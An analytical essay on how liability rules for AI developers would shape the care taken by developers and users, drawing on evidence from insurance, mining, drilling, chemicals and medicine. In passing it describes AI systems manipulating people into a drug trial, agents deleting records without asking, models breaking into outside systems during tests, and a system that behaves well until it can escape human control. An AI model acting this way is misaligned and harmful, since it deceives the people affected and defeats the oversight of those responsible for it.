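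An AI developer can be in either position. If an agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can block it from deleting records, much as a factory owner can put a guard on a machine. But the developer is more like the owner of the mine when avoiding a mistake depends on something only the hospital knows, such as that a "duplicate" appointment is really a second scan for a different illness.

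Car insurance is a third case. Under no-fault laws, injured people claim mostly from their own insurer and have a limited right to sue the driver who hit them. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 American states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that reducing drivers' liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the same research, puts the increase at about 10%. Drivers may have gone a little faster, driven more or been more willing to drive after drinking.

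Unlike the pilots and miners, the drivers in this study often hurt other people. This makes them more like a hospital whose agent harms patients, so the study may be a better guide to how such a hospital would behave if the developer paid. The comparison isn't exact, because no-fault laws moved the cost to insurers, not car makers.

### Do people check AI less when someone else is accountable?

No published experiment appears to have changed who is legally liable for an AI system's mistakes and then measured how carefully people check its work. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. They concluded that there is not yet evidence on whether people are less sceptical of a chatbot when an organisation such as an airline or hospital backs it. Most of the studies recorded only whether people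 followed the AI's answer, and few measured whether they doubted or checked it.

The closest experiment is *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which changed how 180 participants were rewarded for decisions they made with an AI's advice. Better incentives reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved decisions. Dynamic incentives worked, but fixed ones encouraged people to game the system. So people check more when checking earns them a better reward. But a reward during an experiment is immediate and certain, whereas liability for an AI accident is a small chance of a large bill years later.

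People also rely too much on AI for reasons that have nothing to do with liability. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Lawyers are an even clearer example, because they are fully responsible for what they file. Some have still filed documents without checking citations that an AI made up, and courts in several countries have punished them for it.

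Moral hazard and over-reliance look the same to an observer, because in both cases the user doesn't check the AI's answer. With moral hazard, the user knows the answer might be wrong but doesn't bother to check because someone else will pay for a mistake. With over-reliance, the user overestimates the AI or doesn't consider whether it might be wrong. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving everyone the same AI and the same information, but telling only half of them that the developer would cover any loss.

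Making users pay is a good remedy for moral hazard but a poor one for over-reliance, because someone who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to look for it, whoever is liable. General warnings don't help much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether they took its advice. Links to sources worked better, because they make checking easier. Explanations on their own made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

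The developer or deployer decides whether an answer comes with sources or just a convincing explanation. Developer liability could therefore make users more careful in some cases, because it gives the developer a reason to make errors easier to spot. An economic model by Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) has a similar result. In the model, it is best to make users fully liable for harm to others if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly, but if they overestimate it, moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can be better and may even lead users to put in more effort.

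Making the user liable can also make the user less careful. *AI and Increased Medical Liability?* asked American adults, German adults and German doctors to judge a doctor who had followed or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, a doctor who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than one who rejected it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might then follow the AI without thinking about whether the patient is unusual. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) conclude that holding an AI's operator liable can be worthwhile only if it gets the operator to monitor the system.

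Less checking isn't always a problem, though. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) discusses guidance for American lawyers that ties the right amount of checking to the tool and the task. Under that guidance, a lawyer can check less if earlier testing gives good reason to rely on the results. If liability made AI systems much more accurate, users could sensibly spend less time checking their output. The worry is that users will cut back more than the improvement justifies.

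### Which AI harms depend on the user?

People have strong reasons to avoid fatal accidents even if someone else would pay. Fishback and Kantor expect moral hazard to be weakest for deaths, because the victim doesn't share in the money. But the risk of death didn't always make coal miners careful. Skipping the props usually did no harm, sometimes caused a sprain and occasionally killed the miner, so the shortcut could look worthwhile on most days.

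Moral hazard should be strongest when money makes up for nearly all the user's loss, or when the loss falls on someone else. Many AI harms fit neither description, and in some cases no user could have prevented the harm.

| Harm | Could the user's care prevent it? | Likely effect of full developer liability on the user |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's own invoices | Often, with backups and narrow permissions | Less care, because money covers most of the loss |
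| An agent cancels patients' scans | Often, but the patients suffer the harm | Less care, unless the hospital still pays part of the cost |
| A lawyer files an invented citation | Yes, by looking it up | Little change, because the lawyer still faces punishment |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts | Rarely, since the user is the vulnerable person | Very little |
| A criminal uses a model to write malware | The user wants to cause the harm | None through carelessness |
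| A model breaks into outside systems during the developer's tests | No, because there is no outside user | None |

Moral hazard is therefore a good argument against full developer liability for business software, where the customer chooses the permissions and keeps the backups, but a poor one when a model escapes from a test or harms a child. Bystanders, such as the patient with the missing scan, can rarely protect themselves in any of these cases, so full developer liability would do little to make them less careful.

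Users may also be able to prevent less harm as agents do more work on their own. A hospital employee can review one change to a calendar, but probably not ten thousand made overnight. The hospital would then be much like the mine owner who couldn't afford a supervisor in every room, and more of the useful precautions would have to be built into the agent.

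## What happens when the harm is larger than the company can pay?

No company can lose more than it owns. A developer worth $5 billion has as much at stake in a $10 billion disaster as in a $200 billion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger one. Oil producers and industrial plants seem to take less care when someone else may have to pay part of the cost. A developer worth more than $1 trillion could pay for most accidents, but not for the worst ones that people worry about.

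### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it did $30,000 of harm, because that is all they can lose. In the economic model, the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)H, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and H is the harm. A judgment-proof company instead minimizes x + p(x)A, where A is the value of its assets.

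A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will take too little care and take up activities that do more harm than good. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could do billions of dollars of damage. It might build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

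Limited assets reduce a company's care more under strict liability than under negligence. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable company with very few assets takes no care, and its care rises gradually as it gets richer. Under negligence, a poor company behaves the same way, but once it has enough assets, it jumps to the level of care that courts require, even though it still couldn't pay for the full harm. It does so because meeting that standard frees it from liability, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payout less likely. A developer that couldn't pay for all the harm it caused might therefore be less careful if it were fully responsible for harm than under ordinary negligence law.

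### A $200 billion disaster and a $5 billion company

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety regimes for a model that might do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns below are calculated from the example's figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to everyone | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
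|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is better for society, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one. Moving from basic to comprehensive would cost the developer another $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm. It would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $45 million, because the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion.

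By the same kind of calculation, the result under negligence depends on which regime courts require. If they require the advanced regime, the developer adopts it, because paying $50 million and owing nothing is better than an expected cost of $60 million. If they require the comprehensive regime, the developer chooses the basic one instead and accepts a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, but that seems right only for the advanced one. Doing nothing costs the developer $100 million on average, so the threat of losing its assets could not by itself make it spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime. A court that tried to set the best standard would require the comprehensive regime, so negligence does better than strict liability here only if the court sets a lower standard.

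A developer with more assets behaves better. The example's figures again imply that strict liability leads to the advanced regime once the developer has more than $8 billion, and to the comprehensive regime above about $37.5 billion. Negligence leads to the comprehensive regime above $30 billion, if courts require that regime. If they require only the advanced regime, the developer has no legal reason to do more, however rich it becomes. Negligence is therefore better when the developer's assets fall somewhat short of what strict liability needs to work, while strict liability is safer when the developer is rich and courts might require too little.

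Shavell treats care as effort, but another article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that if care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence does. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost its safety budget anyway, so the budget costs it slightly less than it appears to. In Ramakrishnan's example, this lowers the expected cost of the comprehensive regime by only $0.2 million.

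Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to work better inside the company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell managers that following or exceeding best practice gives some protection from bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks the general counsel can't make that argument under strict liability, so lawyers and compliance staff would lose influence to businesspeople and programmers. This is a little too strong, since even the basic regime halves the developer's chance of going bankrupt. But it's easier to persuade managers to pay for a legal defence than for a slightly smaller chance of bankruptcy.

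### What happened when Texas drillers had to post bonds

The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from oil and gas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law that made it harder for producers to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. The law passed in June 2001 and, from March 2002, required each producer to post a bond when it renewed its annual licence. Under the bond, another company would pay up to a set amount if the producer didn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each bond's price on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

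Many of these producers were tiny. Boomhower reports that a fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year. In the first year of the rule, about 15% of producers left the industry, compared with 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left, while the largest fifth left at about the same rate as before. The smaller producers that stayed produced around 5% less.

The damage fell by much more. Producers that went out of business left behind about 16 unplugged "orphan" wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Small drillers accounted for the improvement, and the American Economic Association notes that large drillers' violations hardly changed. This fits Shavell's theory well, because large drillers already had enough money at stake to be careful.

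Blowouts, uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69%. That figure is less certain, because Boomhower couldn't match blowouts to particular companies and the fall is closer to 51% when the comparison includes neighbouring Louisiana. He measures the fall in violations and blowouts from the month the law passed, before anyone had to post the new bond, so if the rule caused the whole fall, producers must have prepared early. Texas changed several other drilling rules at about the same time, but most of them concerned procedure.

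Part of the improvement came from bad producers leaving, not from producers becoming more careful. An AI developer that can't pay for the harm it might do could also respond to a rule like this by closing or selling its model to a richer company. That might be a good result, but it would leave fewer companies in the market.

### Hiding the risk in a subsidiary

A rich company can make part of itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Victims can then usually collect only what the subsidiary has.

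Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how much this matters for pollution. The American Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average of $43 million each. Courts in some parts of the country used to make a parent company pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's cleanup if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the ability to. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that the parent had to pay as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting site. The ruling changed the law in some regions and left it much the same in others, so Akey and Appel could compare plants in both.

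Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. Akey and Appel found that these plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes aimed at reducing pollution. Their output and employment didn't noticeably change. In the terms used for AI developers, their care level fell while their activity level stayed about the same.

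The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, as we would expect if the ruling caused it. But the rise was a modest 5% to 9%, and it was in routine releases of waste, not disasters. Akey and Appel also cite a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin that linked strict liability, which doesn't require fault, to fewer environmental accidents, so it can work when someone is able to pay.

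Other research suggests that companies move risks this way fairly often. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning oil and gas wells tend to pass to companies with less revenue. The new owners produce about as much from the wells as the old owners did, but are less likely to plug them. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study in which one extra layer of companies was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence, because companies with dirty plants may have more reason to add layers.

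An AI developer could do something similar by training a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, or by licensing it to a start-up that then counts as the developer. Full developer liability would make this more attractive, because the developer would have more liability to avoid. A legislature could respond by making parent companies pay, one of the remedies Shavell suggests.

### A company with nothing left to lose

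A company close to bankruptcy may go beyond neglecting safety and gamble on a dangerous release. Suppose a developer has $1 billion left and owes $3 billion for an earlier accident. A careful release of its next model would earn $1 billion, all of which would go to the people it owes. A rushed release has a 30% chance of earning $4 billion and a 70% chance of earning nothing and doing $5 billion of new harm. If the gamble succeeds, the developer pays its debts and keeps $2 billion. If it fails, the developer goes bankrupt, as it would have after the careful release. The owners therefore prefer the rushed release, although it does far more harm than good on average.

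In this example, liability for the first accident makes the second one likely, so full liability could itself lead a developer to gamble. Lenders or a bankruptcy court might step in before that happens.

Economists disagree about how often companies in financial trouble gamble. Akey and Appel cite three studies that found signs of it and three that found evidence against it. In their own data, the extra pollution came from companies near financial distress or with existing environmental liabilities. They suggest that these companies skipped pollution controls to free up cash for more urgent needs. A struggling AI developer seems more likely to cut its testing budget than to bet everything on one release, and either could hurt people.

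Developers without debt can also face this pressure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an "existential" race for market share among the most advanced AI developers. A company that expects to fail unless it releases first has less to lose from releasing too early.

### Does a trillion-dollar valuation solve the problem?

A developer worth $1.75 trillion on the stock market would have far more to lose than Ramakrishnan's. Its market value would be more than 40 times the $37.5 billion at which strict liability leads to the comprehensive regime.

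But a company's market value depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn, and a catastrophe could erase much of that value in a day. Customers might leave, and a government might order the company to switch off the model that brings in most of its income. The victims would then be suing a company worth much less than before.

A company's inability to pay for all the harm would be bad for the victims, but it weakens deterrence less than it might seem to, because shareholders lose the money whether it goes to victims or disappears. In Ramakrishnan's example, a $1.75 trillion developer would choose the comprehensive regime even if nobody could sue it, as long as the disaster would cut its value by a little over 2%. Liability matters more when the harm would leave the business intact, for instance because the victims aren't customers. In those cases the company would still have the money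 to pay.

The judgment-proof problem comes back if the harm is large enough. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to the interviewer on AXRP, although Weil says there that courts tend to use somewhat lower figures. At $10 million each, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, almost six times the developer's $1.75 trillion value.

Ramakrishnan also describes a developer with two ways to release a model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A developer worth $1.75 trillion has some reason, because the riskier release adds $7.5 billion to its own expected loss. But it would still choose that release for an extra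 profit of, say, $10 billion, even though the expected harm rises by $40 billion. A company that size might also hope for a government bailout, which Trout lists as one thing that weakens the incentive to take care.

Most developers are worth far less than $1 trillion. One possible rule would bar companies from building dangerous models unless they have enough assets to pay for the harm they could cause. Shavell objects that such a rule also shuts out companies that could pay the expected cost of that harm. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected cost is only $100,000. A firm that could easily pay $100,000 but not several million would have to close. In AI, the rule would protect the largest companies from competition.

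Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation, compulsory insurance and criminal penalties. The threat of prison may deter managers who care little about losing the company's money.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil would instead make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have done far more, the developer would owe punitive damages for the larger risk as well as compensation for the actual injury. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Nobody wanted the system to deceive anyone, which suggests that the developer released a system it didn't control.

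On AXRP, Weil suggests how a court might work out the amount. Suppose the odds that a release kills a million people are one in 10,000, and the odds that it wipes out humanity are one in a million. The first risk comes to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life. The second comes to about 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, counting only people alive today. The court would spread the total over the smaller cases the release could be expected to cause, which Weil calls "warning shots".

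The remedy could work even for Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer. Suppose warning shots are 40 times as likely as the $200 billion disaster, which means a 40% chance of one under the basic regime, and each leads to a $5 billion punitive award. The developer then expects to pay $2 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. If the same 40-to-1 ratio holds under the other regimes, the advanced regime costs the developer $1.05 billion in total and the comprehensive one $400 million. The developer therefore picks the comprehensive regime, even though it could never pay for the disaster.

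How much harm punitive damages can cover depends on how common warning shots are. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as a company can insure. Weil thinks insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion. With only 10 warning shots per catastrophe, it would be $100 billion, which Weil accepts is probably too little for the most extreme risks. Punitive damages could still help with smaller risks when the ratio is low. For the $5 billion developer, about eight warning shots per disaster would be enough to make the comprehensive regime its cheapest choice.

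The most worrying systems may not cause any smaller harms before a catastrophe. Weil concedes that an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. The lawsuits would then mostly involve clumsier systems. A developer could also train its model to avoid small, visible mistakes without reducing the larger danger. Weil proposes awarding the most damages where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, but a court would need to know which precautions do both, and often even the developer won't know.

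Juries would also have to estimate the risk. An expert for the victims might say that the chance of extinction was one in a million, while the developer's expert says one in 100 million. Using the lower estimate would reduce the $80 billion to $800 million. Weil replies that juries only have to be roughly right on average, because a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to what it expects to pay. The jury would consider how risky the developer should have thought this particular system was, and the way the system failed would be some evidence of that. Weil's reply is reasonable if juries make mistakes in both directions. But juries would have no past catastrophes to check their estimates against, so the estimates could easily be too high every time, or too low every time.

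American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that took reasonable care would owe none. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages relative to compensation, so a $1 million injury could not support an $80 billion award. Legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

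Even a lawful damages award might be more than the developer can pay. An award that left it barely solvent could also give it a reason to gamble on its next release.

The remedy also depends on outsiders finding out that there was a near miss. If a harm looks like an ordinary accident, the victim will get ordinary compensation, and the developer may be the only one with records showing that it was a near miss.

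## Does the threat of lawsuits stop developers looking for dangers?

Liability can make a developer less willing to look for dangers, because whatever it finds may become evidence against it. The effect should be strongest when outsiders would struggle to trace the harm to the developer's model. Makers of toxic chemicals seem to have responded to this incentive for decades. There is much less evidence about AI developers, and some have published findings that made their own models look bad.

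### From a test result to evidence in court

Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent tests it on a mock booking system, and in three runs out of 1,000 it deletes live records without asking. An engineer writes this up and sends it to a manager. The developer adds a safeguard that stops most of the deletions and releases the agent. A year later, a hospital loses its bookings and a patient's illness gets worse.

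In an American lawsuit, the patient's lawyer can demand the developer's test records during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The engineer's report helps prove causation because it shows the model can delete bookings on its own. It also proves the developer knew about the danger before the release. The jury can add punitive damages if it decides the developer consciously ignored a serious risk.

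Ramakrishnan accepts that a company can use its testing as proof of reasonable care, but warns that the same record creates "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". Even if nobody could sue, companies would have some reason to avoid bad news, because it puts customers off. Lawsuits give them more reason to avoid it, and the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would increase that incentive.

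Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse in AI than in industries where a regulator makes companies test their products. This difference has shrunk now that California and New York require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols. But AI developers also have most of the expertise in their field, so if they don't look for a danger in their own models, there may be nobody else who can.

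### What chemical makers didn't find out

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Someone who gets cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer hasn't done that research, probably nobody has, and the victim has no case. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does the research risks discovering a long-term danger and giving victims' lawyers the evidence they need.

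Many American courts protect a manufacturer whose testing was "state of the art", meaning it took account of all the knowledge available at the time. Wagner thinks this defence is too unreliable to encourage testing. Victims can often choose which state to sue in, and some states don't recognise the defence. If a court decides the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses its protection and its own test results count against it.

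Wagner also collected data on 43 chemicals. A chemical typically had 10 to 1,000 times as many patent mentions as toxicity studies. The number of patents mentioning a chemical had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies on it (0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But the number of epidemiological studies, which look for harm in groups of exposed people, was strongly correlated with the number of reported court cases (0.94).

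Lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, increased after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects. Scientists later increasingly thought the drug was at most a weak cause. A manufacturer might therefore fear research even if it believes its product is safe, because one worrying result can bring years of lawsuits before better studies are done.

These data show that studies and lawsuits are correlated, but not that fear of lawsuits stopped companies from doing studies. Universities and research institutions produced 95% of the more recent studies of people, so few were in-house company research. Lawsuits can also lead to studies by attracting researchers and funding, as they did with Bendectin. Wagner accepts that nobody can prove that liability rules made manufacturers avoid learning about their products.

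Individual cases are more direct evidence. A scientific director at A.H. Robins, maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, wrote in a memo that the company had "inadequate support data from animal studies" on the device's long-term safety. According to Wagner, companies such as Robins often put off basic tests even after learning of a possible problem. Ignorance didn't protect Robins, which went bankrupt after the device seriously injured tens of thousands of women.

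Wagner's argument is about harm that appears years after exposure. Many AI harms appear at once, and people can usually prove those. A hospital doesn't need a laboratory study to show that an agent deleted its bookings, and a chat transcript shows what a chatbot told a teenager. Skipping tests gives a developer little protection in those cases. The comparison with chemicals fits slow or scattered harms better, such as a chatbot that makes a small share of its users more delusional over several months. The developer may have the only data that could reveal the pattern.

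### Which rule discourages testing more?

In theory, strict liability rewards safety research. Wagner objects that this assumes victims can prove what caused their injuries without the developer's research. If they can't, the developer may save money by not doing that research.

Suppose an agent has a flaw that would do $100 million of harm. A free test would reveal it, and a $10 million fix would cut the harm to $40 million. Victims can trace 90% of the harm to the agent if they have the test results, but only 30% if they don't.

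| Rule | Developer's cost if it doesn't test | Developer's cost if it tests and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and all the harm is easy to trace | $100 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability, and the harm is hard to trace without test results | $30 million | $46 million |
| Negligence, and the court accepts the fix as reasonable care | $30 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, and the court says the developer shouldn't have released a model with a known flaw | $30 million | $46 million, plus any punitive damages |

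Testing and fixing halves the total cost to society in every row, from $100 million to $50 million. But in the second and fourth rows, the developer would not run the test even though it is free. The negligence rows apply only if the court would call it careless not to test. Otherwise, releasing without testing would cost the developer nothing.

A negligence rule encourages developers to test for dangers if courts reliably reward testing, but discourages them if courts treat the results as an admission of fault. Under strict liability, what the developer knew matters less, but juries still tend to award more for pain and suffering, and to add punitive damages, when a company has behaved badly. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks developers would then have too little incentive to take care.

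Ramakrishnan's main worry about strict liability is that it makes evidence that a model caused harm more damaging to its developer. A developer might be choosing between letting people download a model and letting them use it only through the developer's own servers. The download is riskier because criminals can use the model unmonitored. But if someone uses a downloaded model for a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model it was, whereas the developer's servers could have kept a log. A strictly liable developer might choose the download for that reason. Under negligence, it would have to consider that a court might call the riskier release careless.

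This example probably exaggerates the effect on commercial developers, which would lose the income from selling access to the model. The same incentive could have more influence on decisions that involve less money, such as how long to keep logs or whether to investigate a strange complaint. Wagner quotes a 1987 newspaper report that companies were learning not only which documents to destroy but "which ones never to create in the first place".

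### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also force companies to reveal dangers they already know about. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira argue that this is an overlooked advantage of negligence liability. In a negligence case, the court examines what the defendant knew, when it knew it and whether its competitors were more careful. The findings help customers and regulators decide whether to trust the company. A strict liability case can end without this inquiry, once the victim has shown that the product caused the harm.

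The theory might explain why some doctors' organisations asked in the 1990s for strict liability, which would make doctors easier to sue successfully. Insurance covers the damages, but it can't restore a doctor's reputation after a finding of carelessness, which strict liability doesn't require.

Even cases that settle can expose a danger. The *Chicago Tribune* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008 for an investigation of dangerous cots and car seats that drew on sworn testimony from parents' lawsuits. The testimony was already available when the cases settled. Jacob and Shapira acknowledge that most settlements are confidential, so much of this benefit is lost. They consider mandatory arbitration worse because it keeps the dispute out of court from the start.

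Car recalls provide some evidence that lawyers find dangers others miss. Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, studied recalls that followed lawsuits, including those over General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags. Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation’s Safety Role* (2019), a summary by a group that campaigns to protect the right to sue, reports that these recalls were on average four times as large as others and that most involved more dangerous defects. Some of the lawsuits uncovered defects that the manufacturer hadn't known about, or hadn't known the extent of.

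Lawyers prefer cases with many badly injured clients, so recalls that follow lawsuits would tend to be large and serious even if the regulator would have found the same defects later. But the regulator doesn't seem to concentrate on the worst defects. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, found that among recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998, those the government started were larger but involved less hazardous defects than the rest. Lawyers may therefore add to the regulator's work by pursuing the defects that hurt people most.

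Lawyers who defend companies disagree about how lawsuits affect a manufacturer's openness. Alston & Bird (2015), a law firm, warned that the growing number of lawsuits over recalls could make carmakers less willing to talk freely to the safety regulator. Lorimer, Howard and Wolfe (2025), in *The Intersection Between Product Compliance and Product Liability*, agree that a recall can attract lawsuits, but add that a prompt recall can be a good defence against them. A developer that quickly withdraws a faulty model might have the same defence.

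In discovery, a court can order a developer to hand over test results only if the developer ran the tests. The European presumption against developers that withhold evidence has a similar gap, since a developer cannot withhold results it never produced. The broader presumption for very technical cases helps more, because the developer gains less from not knowing about a danger.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

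Some fields have tried to learn from mistakes by making it safer to admit them. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. People are more willing to trust NASA because it can't fine or suspend them.

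*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar voluntary database for AI incidents, run by the American standards agency NIST. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few developers of the most advanced models. A detailed report of what a model did might be enough to identify its developer. Reports from deployers and users would be easier to anonymize.

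In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, offering compensation when the care had been unreasonable, and defending themselves in court when they thought it had been reasonable. In a 2010 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the change.

| Monthly average per 100,000 patient visits | Before | After |
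|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The hospitals' total liability costs fell by about 59%. The programme may not have caused the whole drop, because malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the study. But the results are good evidence that a hospital can admit its mistakes without being sued much more often.

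The Michigan programme is the more useful model for liability, because the hospitals kept paying for the harm they caused. An AI developer could likewise tell a hospital about a fault and offer compensation before anyone sued. This would be harder if the developer didn't know who had been hurt, as with the patients whose scans disappeared.

People can also learn from claims. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice. They credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths. AI insurers could do something similar if they are willing to share their data.

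### Making ignorance more expensive

Another option is to punish companies for not looking. Wagner (2022) argues in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and investigate the harms they have deliberately avoided learning about. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra if it failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, and could also pay extra if it hadn't hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally.

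These penalties would change the incentives of a developer that expects victims to win. They would have less effect on slow or scattered harms, because the developer makes the extra payment only if a victim wins a lawsuit, and the developer's ignorance makes winning difficult. Ramakrishnan doubts that the penalties would be enough, and would also have the law require developers to investigate risks in advance. Such a law would need careful design, since regulation can create the same problem as liability. Wagner (2004) points out that companies have reason to keep quiet about a danger if reporting it brings them extra rules, and that they also spend money on discrediting other people's research.

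### What AI developers do

AI developers haven't stopped looking for dangers or publishing what they find. Trout and colleagues note that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Developers have also published accounts of their models breaking into outside companies' systems during tests.

These examples show that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence developers completely, but they may not be typical. A report that a model is very good at hacking is alarming, but it also advertises the model's abilities. A report that a chatbot makes some depressed users worse has no such benefit for the developer, and it could help the next family that sues.

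The lawsuits against OpenAI give developers reasons both to test their models and to be careful about what they write down. According to several complaints that Ramakrishnan cites, OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day. The families allege that it squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week and overruled staff who wanted more time. If a jury believes this, the missing tests will count against the company, but so will any written objections from its safety staff. That might lead a cautious manager at another developer to discourage staff from putting objections in writing.

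OpenAI also uses its testing as a defence. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, it said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on mental health, and that the model had passed. It pointed to its published safety scorecard. Being able to defend themselves this way gives developers a reason to run tests and publish the results, though mainly tests they expect their models to pass.

Little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows lawyers telling AI developers what to test, record or publish. That isn't very reassuring, because companies' conversations with their lawyers are usually confidential. Former staff or documents from the current lawsuits may eventually reveal more.

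Outside testers can find some of the dangers that developers would rather not look for. But Ramakrishnan notes that the leading independent testing groups rely on developers for access to models, and that former employees of those developers founded many of the groups. A tester that embarrassed a developer, or gave evidence against it in court, might not get access to its next model.

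## Does having a responsible company create false confidence that AI can be controlled?

Full developer liability might mislead people about how safe AI is. If the law says that one company answers for everything a model does, a hospital might assume that the company knows what the model will do. The argument runs like this:

1. People usually hold someone responsible only for what that person could control.
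2. A law that makes the developer responsible for all harm therefore suggests that the developer controls its AI.
3. Regulators, customers and the developer itself then ask for fewer independent checks.
4. If the developer's control is actually poor, people suffer harm that those checks would have prevented.

This is closer to the over-reliance described earlier than to moral hazard, because the hospital doesn't suspect a danger. Making it share the cost would therefore do little to help.

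Developers' control over their most capable models was clearly imperfect in 2026, but there is little evidence that liability makes people think otherwise.

### Can anyone answer for a machine that nobody can predict?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can answer for it because they can know how it will behave. But the maker of a machine that learns can't predict, even in principle, what it will do, so Matthias concludes that the maker can't be morally responsible or liable for the results. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which machines cause harm and nobody can properly answer for it.

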